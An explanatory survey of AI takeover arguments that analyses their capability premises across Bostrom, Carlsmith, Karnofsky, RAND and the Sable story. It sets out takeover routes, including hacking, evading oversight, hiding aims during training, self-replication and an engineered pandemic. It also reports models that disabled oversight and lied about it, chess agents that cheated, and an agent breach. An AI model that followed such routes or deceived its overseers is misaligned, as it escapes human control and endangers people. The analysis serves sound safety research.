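# Capability premises in AI takeover arguments: what they assume and how they are justified

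## What an AI takeover argument claims and where capability premises enter

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control that humans can no longer contest or reverse. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised versions of this worry, and recent progress in AI has revived it. Experts disagree sharply. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that people monitoring it will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence prepared with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, attributes the disagreement to differing views of what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy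 them.

Anyone who argues that AI could take over has to claim that an AI will be able to do certain things, such as persuade people or break into computers, and that doing those things would be enough to overpower humans. Both kinds of claim are capability premises, and critics complain that takeover arguments often assume them without support.

### The basic terms

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "takeover" only for cases in which AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. This excludes a group of people using AI to seize power for themselves, as well as a slow drift into a world too complicated for people to steer. Researchers and officials more often write about "loss of control", a broader term. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it both for AI systems undermining human control in pursuit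 of their own goals and for people passively giving control away.

A capability is something a system can do, and how well it can do it under given conditions. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes this from a propensity, which is what the system tends to do. For example, a chatbot may be able to write a convincing blackmail letter but almost never write one.

Power is also distinct from ability at tasks. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses the word for whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal, such as money, territory, machines, authority and followers. Ability can bring power, but an agent can easily have one without the other. For example, a gifted strategist in a prison cell still has the ability to plan but has nobody to command.

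Two further terms come from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in "virtually all domains of interest". A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that nobody can stop its holder from getting its way. Many authors write instead about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or surpasses humans at all or almost all cognitive tasks, though Carlsmith lists several other senses.

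Compute is the amount of computation available for training or running AI, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. It matters to takeover arguments because it limits how capable a system developers can train and how many copies the developers or the system itself can run at once.

### The argument in four premises

Reduced to its skeleton, the argument goes like this:

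1. Someone will build AI systems with a certain set of abilities, C.
2. C is enough to overpower humans who resist.
3. Some of the systems that have C would try to overpower humans.
4. The result would last.

If all four premises are true, AI systems will take lasting control. Most proponents argue only that this might well happen, and they assign a probability to each premise.

Premises 1 and 2 are the capability premises. The published versions divide the ground differently, and it takes some care to see where each author has put them. Carlsmith has six premises, all dated to 2070. The opening two hold that it will become possible and affordable to build systems which plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, and that there will be strong incentives to build them. That corresponds to premise 1 here. Carlsmith then argues that such systems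 will be hard to align with human intentions and that some will seek power in damaging ways, which is premise 3. Only after that comes the claim that some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and this step contains both the sufficiency of C and the permanence of the outcome. (The sixth premise, that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe, is about how bad it would be.)

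*The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Dung, 2024) starts from the premise that by 2100 humanity will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity. Dung counts an AI as capable of this only if it would succeed if it tried, in the sense that a chess champion is capable of beating a beginner. Under this strong definition, the last step of the argument, from trying to succeeding, follows almost automatically. All the difficulty is therefore in the first premise, where the reader has to accept at once that such an AI can exist, that it can exist by 2100, and that humans could not fend it off.

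Both capability premises depend on C, so raising it makes one easier to believe and the other harder. If C is modest, for example skill at hacking and business strategy somewhat above the best humans, it is fairly easy to believe that someone will build such a system, but much harder to believe that it could defeat everyone who opposed it. If C is full superintelligence, the system looks much more likely to win, since it is by definition better than people at nearly everything intellectual, but the prediction that someone will build it needs much more support. Carlsmith deliberately chose a low bar and describes it as erring on the side of "necessary" rather than "sufficient" for danger, so some systems that meet it might not be very threatening, even in aggregate. Carlsmith adds that no one has yet offered a good threshold that is both necessary and sufficient, and doubts that one exists.

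Premise 2 also depends on facts outside the AI system. Bengio and colleagues list an enabling environment as a separate condition for loss of control, which covers how critical the systems are that an AI works with, what channels it can act through and what people have authorised it to do. The same model poses a different kind of threat when it is confined to a text window than when it runs a cloud provider's data centres. Bales names two more such conditions, that goal-driven AI systems might come to outnumber humans and that humans might voluntarily hand them a great deal of power. The claim that C is enough always assumes some conditions of this kind, so an author who doesn't state them has left out part of the premise.

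The word "power" is also ambiguous. Bales distinguishes power-to, the capacity to get things done, from power-over, the capacity to make others do what they otherwise would not. Holding illegitimate power over someone in itself disempowers them. But one party can gain power-to without disempowering anyone, as when a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and influence and the patients benefit too. The usual reasons for expecting AI systems to gain power concern power-to, so a further argument is needed to show that humans would lose as a result, for instance because the systems would take resources people need or would be motivated to remove people as a threat.

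How capable AI must be for that further argument to work depends on what humans are supposed to lose. Bales considers domination (AI exercises illegitimate power over people), incapacitation (people can no longer build decent lives) and disenfranchisement (humanity loses its say in where civilisation goes). These can occur separately. For example, if AI systems controlled the rest of the galaxy but left the Earth alone, humanity would be largely disenfranchised while ordinary life went on. Bales finds that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong assumptions about AI, and considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

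Premise 3 concerns propensity, which is separate from capability. An AI could have every ability on the list and no inclination to use it against people, or the reverse. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in leading AI models, treats loss of control as requiring both. Propensity and capability also need different evidence. In a 2025 experiment that *SysAdmin* describes, Bondarenko and colleagues had AI agents try to beat a chess program, and some agents that were losing cheated by manipulating the game or disabling the opponent. This is informative about what the agents will do under pressure to win, but it is very weak evidence that they could defeat a security service.

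Researchers do not always distinguish capabilities from propensities. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) grades the evidence for eight properties relevant to loss of control, which it introduces as "capability-focused". Persuasion and autonomous replication fit that label, but reward hacking, the exploiting of loopholes in how a task is scored, is at least as much a matter of what a system tends to do. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), evaluators have mostly measured capabilities, and methods for measuring propensities lag behind. In that paper's tests, systems with similar capabilities differed predictably in performance when they differed in traits such as risk aversion.

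Capability and propensity cannot be fully separated. A model that deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous skills will look less capable than it is, so its measured capability depends on a propensity. Bales also points out that the motive to control humans may vary with capability. A system far more capable than humans might not need their labour or fear their resistance, and so might have less reason to rule over them, although it could still harm them by taking resources they need to live.

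Premise 4 separates a takeover from a disaster that humans survive and reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that this premise needs its own argument, because severe disruption does not by itself show that recovery has become impossible. Part of that argument is again about capability, since an AI that could not keep its machines running without people would have trouble keeping the power it had seized.

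### Possible, expected and sufficient

The claim that an AI "could" out-persuade or out-plan humanity may mean that the ability is possible in principle, that it is likely to arrive by some date, or that it would be enough for a takeover. These claims need different evidence, but people making takeover arguments often move from one to another without noting the change.

The main evidence that machines could think better than humans is that human performance is not a natural limit. Carlsmith, following Bostrom, notes that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run at around two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. Signals in the brain travel at a few hundred metres a second, and optical signals travel roughly a million times faster. Machines already beat people at many particular tasks. These facts make a better-than-human thinker hard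 to rule out, but they don't show when one might be built.

Expectations about dates rest on trends and forecasts. In 2021 Carlsmith estimated a roughly 65% chance that systems with the relevant abilities would be feasible by 2070, drawing on projections of computing power, a public forecasting site and a survey of experts. Dung bases the case for 2100 largely on the observation that language models have kept improving as developers made them larger. Someone can accept such forecasts and still doubt that takeover would follow. Carlsmith put the probability of the whole chain of six premises at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in a May 2022 note. The gap between 65% and those figures comes partly from doubt about whether the systems would seek power at all and partly from doubt about whether they would win.

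Sufficiency is the hardest of the three to get evidence for, because it depends on how an AI would fare against opposition. People resisting a takeover would have weapons, institutions and the off switches. They would also have their own AI systems, and Bales suggests that in a world without one dominant AI, they might ally with some systems against others. A test in which nobody tries to stop the AI provides very little evidence about whether it could overcome such resistance.

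An argument from the game of Go shows how "could" can shift from meaning that nothing rules out an AI victory to meaning that the AI would win. In 2016 and 2017 researchers published programs that had surpassed the best human players. Suppose someone reasons that because a machine has out-planned the world's best at a deep strategic game, an AI could out-plan a general staff, and therefore could defeat an army. The Go result establishes that a machine can exceed humans at planning in a game with fixed rules and a board that both players can see. It doesn't establish when, if ever, a machine will do the same in war, where most of the situation is hidden. Even a perfect strategist also needs vehicles, fuel and somebody to carry out the orders. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that exceptional performance on a cognitive task is not evidence of a complete pathway to catastrophe, since each step needs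 its own support.

Sceptics can make the opposite error of taking the limits of current AI systems to show that more capable systems are impossible or far off. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities but not at levels that would enable loss of control, and the *Singapore Consensus* repeated the judgement in August. But Bengio and colleagues also say that these capabilities continue to improve, and the *Singapore Consensus* adds that the evidence for them is growing.

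### How the demand for justification arose

In 2022 James Fodor, a critic of takeover arguments, examined three recent essays by Ajeya Cotra, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, each of which argued that highly capable AI might seize control from humanity. Fodor complained that people had written at length about when AGI might arrive and how much future lives matter, but much less, and only superficially, about how an AGI would take control. Fodor picked out three abilities that the essays relied on: speeding up science, developing new weapons and manipulating large numbers of people.

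In discussing manipulation, Fodor wrote that an AGI is often "simply defined" as having such abilities, with no explanation of why they should accompany general skill at solving problems. If AGI means, among other things, a system that can talk people into anything, then it is trivially true that an AGI could do so. But predicting that someone will build an AGI then includes predicting that someone will build a system with that ability, and evidence that AI is getting better at mathematics or programming no longer directly supports the prediction. The definition moves the unsupported claim from premise 2 to premise 1. The same objection applies to other capabilities included in the definition. Fodor did not say that the obstacles were insuperable, but asked for a credible account of how an AI would acquire these skills, or of why they follow from broader ones.

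Others had similar complaints. Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence*, a separate series of essays, criticizes Bostrom's case premise by premise. Nintil's blog essay *Set Sail For Fail?* points out that authors often assert the step from AGI to catastrophe without much detail, citing a few assumed capabilities such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Dung, who defends the takeover argument, agrees that warnings of extreme risk have typically lacked systematic arguments.

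By October 2026, Uuk and colleagues had found that most existing analyses of loss of control still relied on high-level arguments or speculative scenarios. They graded 19 empirical studies to see what the experimental evidence could support. Their verdict was "weakly plausible", which rates the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, so the verdict does not cover newer models. None of the 19 scored high on external validity, the degree to which a result in an artificial test carries over to real use. The reviewers add that responsible researchers may never be able to run a test with high external validity for the most dangerous properties.

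## The capabilities that takeover arguments assume

Authors disagree about which abilities belong in C, the set on which both capability premises depend. Some ask what an AI would need to beat the whole world, some what would make it worth worrying about, and some what it would need to kill everyone. Their lists overlap, but the same word can refer to very different levels of ability in different lists.

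### Four lists

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has the most demanding list, six "cognitive superpowers":

- Intelligence amplification, for making itself smarter
- Strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- Social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- Hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure
- Technology research, for creating weapons, surveillance or space transport
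- Economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the takeover

According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI that could break into any one company's network would not qualify unless it was also substantially better at hacking than the world's intelligence services, criminal groups and security firms combined, including any AI they were using.

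The AI doesn't have to start with all six superpowers. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers build a "seed AI" that gets better at improving itself until it does most of that work, and it may develop the superpowers it lacked in the process. It then prepares in secret while behaving well, and later acts in the open. Intelligence amplification matters most in this scenario, because an AI that had it could develop the rest. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a map of the book's reasoning, reduces all this to a single premise, that such a system would have the "cognitive and physical means" to take control of any resource on the planet, people included. The six superpowers are all cognitive, but technology research and economic productivity are supposed to supply the physical means, such as machines and materials.

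Bostrom also argues that fairly modest abilities, perhaps no greater than our own, would be enough for a patient, internally united agent with no opponents to take over much of the accessible universe. Since this agent has no opponents, the claim applies only after an AI takeover and doesn't imply that modest abilities are enough to defeat humanity.

Carlsmith requires a system to have three properties. It must outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy. It must make and carry out plans using models of the world. Those models must also represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over humans reasonably accurately, a property Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*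 (2023) adds situational awareness as a precondition, meaning the system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use.

This list is much easier to satisfy than Bostrom's because a system needs to excel at only some of the tasks. It could qualify through its engineering ability even if it were very bad at talking to people. It has to outperform only the best humans, not civilisation as a whole, and it may consist of many smaller systems, provided that together they can more or less fully automate the tasks. Carlsmith also notes that the tasks that bring power can change with society and technology. Hacking, for instance, is more useful to an attacker when armies run on networked software.

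Bengio and colleagues give a non-exhaustive list of seven abilities relevant to loss of control: agentic capabilities (acting autonomously, planning and using tools to reach goals despite obstacles), deception, theory of mind (inferring what people believe and want), situational awareness, oversight evasion (bypassing or disabling monitoring), persuasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation (an AI creating or maintaining copies or variants of itself). Most of these would help an AI escape supervision, but none is a means of defeating an army, and the list does not include weapons research. They set no level for any of the abilities and acknowledge that experts do not agree on exactly what combination or level loss of control would require. The list is useful for deciding what to test, but it does not settle premise 2.

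The early signs of these abilities reported in February 2026 came mostly from laboratories. Some models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. But agents lost track of long tasks, and models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.

That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the first thematic brief from the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had now coincided in a real system. This is better evidence than a laboratory test, because the target was a real company. But the panel also found that people had overlooked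 basic cybersecurity practices, so the agents may not have needed much skill. Someone also stopped them. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it says the uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

The fourth list comes from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon asked what an AI would need to kill every human. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) quotes their four requirements: the objective of causing extinction, the ability to integrate with key cyber-physical systems (computers that control machinery), the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping while avoiding detection. The objective is a propensity, and the other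 three are capabilities.

The table compares the lists. A dash means the list does not name the ability. Carlsmith's entries marked "example" are tasks, and a system needs only some of them.

| Ability | Bostrom | Carlsmith | RAND | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Strategizing | Agentic planning, strategic awareness | – | Agentic capabilities |
| Influencing people | Social manipulation | Persuasion (example) | Persuading or deceiving people | Persuasion, deception, theory of mind |
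| Controlling computers and machines | Hacking | – | Integration with cyber-physical systems | – |
| Research and engineering | Technology research, intelligence amplification | Science, engineering (examples) | – | – |
| Acquiring money | Economic productivity | Business strategy (example) | – | – |
| Escaping notice | – | – | Avoiding detection | Situational awareness, oversight evasion |
| Staying in operation | – | – | Surviving without human maintainers | Autonomous replication and adaptation |

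Only the ability to influence people appears on all four lists, and the required level varies. Bostrom's AI would have to be better at it than everyone else combined. A system that met Carlsmith's definition through persuasion would have to be better at it than the best humans. RAND's AI would need only enough of this ability to get help and stay hidden until it had finished. Evidence that an AI can persuade better than a typical person therefore supports some of these premises much more than others.

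### What RAND concluded about extinction

A RAND team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tested its hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that the team asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try, and examined three methods it might use.

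They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and too dispersed for the explosions to reach them all, and the team judged that fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. The team did not rule out extinction from pathogens, but could not determine whether it was a likely risk. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world, so an AI would also have to find and kill communities that had isolated themselves.

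The third method, malicious geoengineering, came closest to refuting the RAND report's hypothesis. In this scenario, an AI secretly arranges for factories to make huge quantities of gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat", though it expresses uncertainty about what AI would contribute.

They concluded that an AI lacking any of the four requirements would fail. Surviving without maintainers is especially demanding, because the AI would have to keep working as society collapsed and the power stations and data centres it ran on lost their staff. Vermeer still thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps unintentionally. The team also accepted that a capable adversary might combine several methods, so that no single one would have to kill everybody.

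Critics replied that RAND should have studied how an AI could take control rather than how it could cause extinction. Conquerors rarely kill everyone they conquer. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, killing roughly 1,000 people in a country of about nine million. An AI that had gained control in a similar way, by showing its strength and disabling resistance, could then cause extinction by any means and at any speed it chose.

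This is a good objection to treating RAND's results as reassurance about takeover. It also removes some of the requirements, since an AI that leaves people alive can have them run the power stations and doesn't need to hunt down isolated villages. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could occupy it. An AI would need some equivalent, such as robots, human followers or control of other people's weapons, and the Dutch example doesn't show how it would get one.

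The same critics pointed out that a more capable AI might not limit itself to the three methods RAND chose. This is a reason to doubt that the study covered every possible method, but it isn't evidence that another would work.

### One superior mind or a very large number of ordinary ones

Proponents have two main ways of arguing that AI could overpower humans. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rely on the quality of an AI's thinking. They argue that a system far better at thinking than any human would find plans and technologies that people cannot anticipate, so it could win even if AI were not yet widespread. They don't have to assume that separately built systems would cooperate or that people had already handed over robots and weapons. But they need two strong premises: that developers can build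 such a system, and that its better thinking would turn into physical power before anyone could stop it.

The other argument relies on the number of AIs. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) briefly recounts the case from superintelligence and then tries to make one that doesn't assume it. Suppose an AI is only about as capable as a human who works remotely from a computer. Training it takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained it could then run, on Karnofsky's estimate, several hundred million copies for a year. Those copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and they could research how to run more copies on the hardware they had. Karnofsky compares the situation to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

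This version doesn't require irresistible persuasion, strategies beyond human comprehension or the leap to superintelligence. It still requires persuasion, hacking and research, but at roughly human level and in enormous quantity. The research premise still isn't trivial, because Karnofsky expects the AI systems to develop advanced weapons and set up robot factories. Limited access to laboratories may also slow the work, even with a hundred million researchers.

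Karnofsky's version also has premises of its own. People could switch off the servers that the AI systems run on, so Karnofsky suggests that the systems would establish an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and factories. Human allies might rent it for them because they had been paid, threatened, or promised better treatment once AI was in charge. Alternatively, the systems might fake productive work on a company's own servers while using them for something else. The AI systems would then need enough military equipment, or enough access to other people's, to win.

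The AI systems would also have to act together. Karnofsky assumes this for the sake of argument, since the essay is about whether an attack could succeed, not whether one would happen. But coordination also affects whether an attack could succeed. The usual objection is that AI systems belonging to rival companies and governments would keep each other in check. Karnofsky answers that the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans matter more, but that holds only if the systems take each other's side. If half of the several hundred million AIs worked loyally for their owners, that half would count towards humanity's defences.

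If AI is widely used, the systems would find it harder to coordinate but would have more resources, because they may already be operating vehicles, drones and parts of companies. If people build only a few systems, one of them could copy itself many times with little competition for server space. Karnofsky thinks the second case may in many ways be more dangerous. Copies of one system are also more likely to share its aims, although they would start with fewer connections to the physical world.

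### What the Sable story needs

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their case with a story about Sable, an advanced reasoning model. According to SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the story is set in the near future, when a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable. Sable has a human-like long-term memory, thinks better the more machines it runs on, and reasons in a form that people can't read. The table lists the story's main steps and the ability each one needs.

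| Step in the story | Ability it needs |
|---|---|
| During a long run on many machines, Sable works out that it would do better free of human control | Long-range planning and strategic awareness |
| It conceals this and influences its own further training so that its aims survive | Deception, and detailed knowledge of how developers train it |
| It gets copies of itself running outside Galvanic's control | Hacking and self-replication |
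| It acquires money and computing power | Fraud, or success in business |
| It recruits people, many of whom don't know what they are working for | Persuasion and management |
| It has a disease created that kills many people and leaves the survivors dependent on AI | Biological research, with human hands to do the laboratory work |
| It replaces the missing workers with machines | Robotics, and survival without human labour |
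| It becomes superintelligent and no longer needs anybody | AI research and very fast technology development |

For much of the story, Sable does things that skilled people could also do, but faster and in many places at once. So although the book argues from superior intelligence, the story borrows a good deal from the argument from numbers. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the aim was "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario". It also says it is entirely plausible that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and that the story could then have jumped almost straight to superintelligence. That shorter version would not need the money, the helpers or the disease, but it would depend almost entirely on how far self-improvement can go and how much an AI could do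 with the result.

A takeover scenario can also drop some of the technical assumptions. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a retelling in which Sable is closer to a scaled-up version of current language models. It has no special long-term memory, reasons in tokens (the word fragments that such models process), and runs as many separate copies instead of one unified mind. The document suggests that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough. If so, premise 1 becomes easier to believe, but the steps in the table still require the same abilities, and the separate copies now have to cooperate.

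A story of this kind can show that a path to takeover has no obvious gap, but not how likely Sable would be to succeed at any step, because Yudkowsky and Soares decide both how well Sable performs and how well the humans respond.

### Are all the abilities needed, or is any one enough?

Most of the steps in the Sable table have substitutes, so Sable may not have to succeed at every one, and the whole sequence may be less improbable than it seems from the number of steps. The effect on the overall probability is easy to calculate.

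If four abilities each have a 50% chance of arriving, and they are independent, meaning that whether one arrives doesn't change the chances of the others, then an AI has a 0.5⁴, or about 6%, chance of having all four. That is its chance of having what it needs if takeover requires all of them. If any one is enough, the AI falls short only when none arrives, which also has about a 6% chance, so its chance of having what it needs is about 94%. In general, for *n* independent abilities that each have probability *p*, the chance of having them all is *p*ⁿ and the chance of having at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

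If either all four abilities arrive or none does, the probability is 50% whether takeover needs all of them or only one.

The four abilities are probably correlated, but not perfectly. Suppose there is a 50% chance of large general progress in AI. If it happens, each ability independently has a 90% chance of arriving, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Each ability still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of having all four is 33% and the chance of having at least one is 67%.

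| How the abilities are related | All four needed | Any one enough |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6% | 94% |
| Partly linked, as in the example | 33% | 67% |
| Rising and falling together | 50% | 50% |

These are the chances that an AI would have the abilities. The chance of a takeover would be lower, because the AI would also have to use those abilities to take over.

Using 50% throughout ignores how strong each ability has to be. An ability that was enough by itself would presumably have to be extraordinary, like one of Bostrom's superpowers. If four independent abilities each had a 5% chance of reaching that level, the chance that at least one would reach it would be about 19%. Abilities that work in combination can be weaker. If each had a 90% chance of reaching the lower level required, the chance of having all four would be about 66%. A scenario that requires all four abilities can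 therefore be more likely than one that requires only one, if that one is hard enough to achieve.

Critics tend to read takeover scenarios as a series of steps that must all succeed, partly because proponents present them as stories in which each event depends on the one before. RAND reasons this way when it concludes that an AI lacking any of the four requirements would fail. Bengio and colleagues, who are not critics, also write that loss of control would require an AI to combine several capabilities in sequence, over long periods and in the real world.

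Proponents more often see a menu. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, lists several ways in which an AI might gain autonomy without breaking out. People might release it for profit, for criminal or terrorist purposes, out of moral conviction, because they were confident it was safe, or because they were close to death and had nothing to lose. It might even stay confined while in practice running a corporation, because its advice had never been wrong and nobody wanted to risk their job by ignoring it. Critics are right, Sotala concedes, that any single detailed scenario carries "lots of burdensome details", each of which makes it less probable. Sotala's response is that A or B or C could happen and any one of them could be bad enough. (The published chapter, as Sotala summarises it, counts routes to disaster in general, and some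 of those disasters would fall short of a takeover.)

Abilities can also substitute for one another. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader argued that an AI without great skill at AI research could use superhuman social manipulation to get human researchers to help it. With enough money, human-level persuasion might suffice, and the AI could get the money through either hacking or business.

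The two readings are compatible. In most scenarios an AI has to escape control, acquire resources and overcome resistance, but there may be several ways to do each. Suppose there are two routes to takeover, each requiring two abilities of its own, and the AI again has an independent 50% chance of having each of the four abilities. Each route then has a 25% chance of being open, and the chance that at least one is open is 44%, compared with 6% if the AI needs all four abilities and 94% if any one is enough.

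Extra options also add less if the same obstacle blocks them all. Five ways of escaping a developer's servers aren't five separate chances if one monitoring system would catch every attempt, or if every escaped copy would need the same scarce hardware. The required abilities can also have a common cause. Someone who expects general reasoning to improve persuasion, hacking and research together will think an AI with one of these abilities probably has the others, so a long list of requirements won't reassure them much.

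## Whether greater intelligence brings power over humans

Karnofsky's argument from numbers and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from superior thinking both assume that a large enough lead in ability leads to control over humans. Proponents usually support this assumption with two comparisons. Humans dominate chimpanzees, although chimpanzees are physically stronger, and the usual explanation is that humans are more intelligent. In chess, an onlooker can predict that a master will beat a novice without knowing which moves the master will play.

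### Chimpanzees and accumulated culture

The difference in brains between humans and chimpanzees came long before most of the difference in power. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people lived in small bands with stone tools and controlled little of the world around them. This history complicates the comparison with chimpanzees, which seems to show that a modest difference in brains can have enormous consequences.

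*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) attributes human success mainly to people sharing their discoveries and accumulating them over generations. Grace imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from the intelligence of everyone who lived between them, and from banks, the internet and other means of cooperating with huge numbers of strangers. On this view, a machine as intelligent as one human would have almost no power without access to what society has built up.

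AI systems may get that access quite easily. Grace guesses that they would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, which would leave them at least as well placed to compete as the simple comparison of brains suggests. So the history of human culture is evidence against the idea that one clever mind would soon control the world, but it is much weaker evidence against Karnofsky's version, which already relies on large numbers of AI systems working together.

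People also start from a different position with AI than chimpanzees did with humans. Chimpanzees didn't build humans, couldn't switch them off and couldn't recruit some of them to help against the others, whereas people may be able to do all of this with AI.

### Chess with missing pieces

Proponents use the chess comparison mainly to answer critics who ask exactly how an AI would win. A novice who could foresee the master's moves would also be a master, so being unable to describe the winning plan is no reason to doubt that one exists. Chess also shows that machines need not stop at the human level. According to Grace, programs reached amateur level in the 1950s and world-champion level in 1997, and have since far surpassed it.

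Chess, like Go, has fixed rules and a board that both players can see, and the players start with equal pieces. A losing player can't change the rules or unplug the opponent. In a conflict with an AI, people would begin with control of the weapons, the factories and the electricity supply, so a closer comparison is a chess game in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces.

Chess players have long evened up unequal games by having the stronger player give up a knight, a rook or even the queen. The handicap needed depends on how much better the stronger player is. Under the Elo rating system, a player who is *d* points ahead can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, counting a win as one and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, and a lead of 2,000 points gives about 0.99999.

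Suppose a handicap is worth 600 rating points. A player who was 400 points ahead would then have an expected score of 0.24, while one who was 2,000 points ahead would still expect more than 0.999. In reality, a missing piece matters more against a strong opponent, who knows how to exploit it. Some handicaps, such as having only a king, make it impossible to checkmate the opponent, however skilled the player is.

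The chess comparison therefore supports the claim that a large lead in skill can overcome a moderate material disadvantage. It doesn't show how large a lead an AI would have, or whether its disadvantage would be closer to missing a knight or to having only a king.

### Capability without power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to inferring control from intelligence. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they call "intelligence" and "superintelligence" slippery concepts that have clouded the discussion, and they split intelligence into capability and power. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment and argue that power is what matters for AI's effects. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes this passage to dispute it.

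In a follow-up essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that human abilities are special because of people's mastery of tools, including AI, and not because of human biology. On this view, takeover arguments should compare an AI with people who have AI tools of their own, and progress in AI will often improve the abilities of both. Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess, where heavy computation gives machines a decisive advantage. For example, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams with simple software at forecasting elections, because much of the remaining error is unavoidable. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

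The second claim is that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor write that these limits are "(and should be)" external, so the claim is partly a recommendation. If people stopped maintaining the limits, the argument would be much weaker.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the takeover scenario "AI 2027", defends the concept of superintelligence by drawing on a satirical 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues. The paper applies the usual objections to superintelligence to size, and concludes that no machine could ever be larger than a human because "larger" might refer to height, weight or volume. But a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree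 shrew. This is a good reply to the complaint that intelligence is too vague to compare, but it doesn't show that the more intelligent party ends up in control.

In its reply, the AI Futures Project also expects the AI companies, the government and the military to matter most and to adopt AI quickly. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in US defence contracts with AI companies. It accepts that power comes largely through institutions, but argues that these institutions will hand it to AI.

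The two sides also disagree about how far AI could exceed human performance. The AI Futures Project argues that it would be odd if the current best human performance were the highest level possible, since geniuses keep losing their records to greater geniuses. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this treats human ability as a biological limit, whereas their claim was about trained people whose tools keep improving. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems come to repeatedly build better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement.

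The comparison between AI and humans with AI tools also assumes that the tools serve their users. A general gains nothing from an AI adviser that secretly favours the other side. And if the AI comes to do nearly all the work, a person using it will be hardly more capable than the AI alone.

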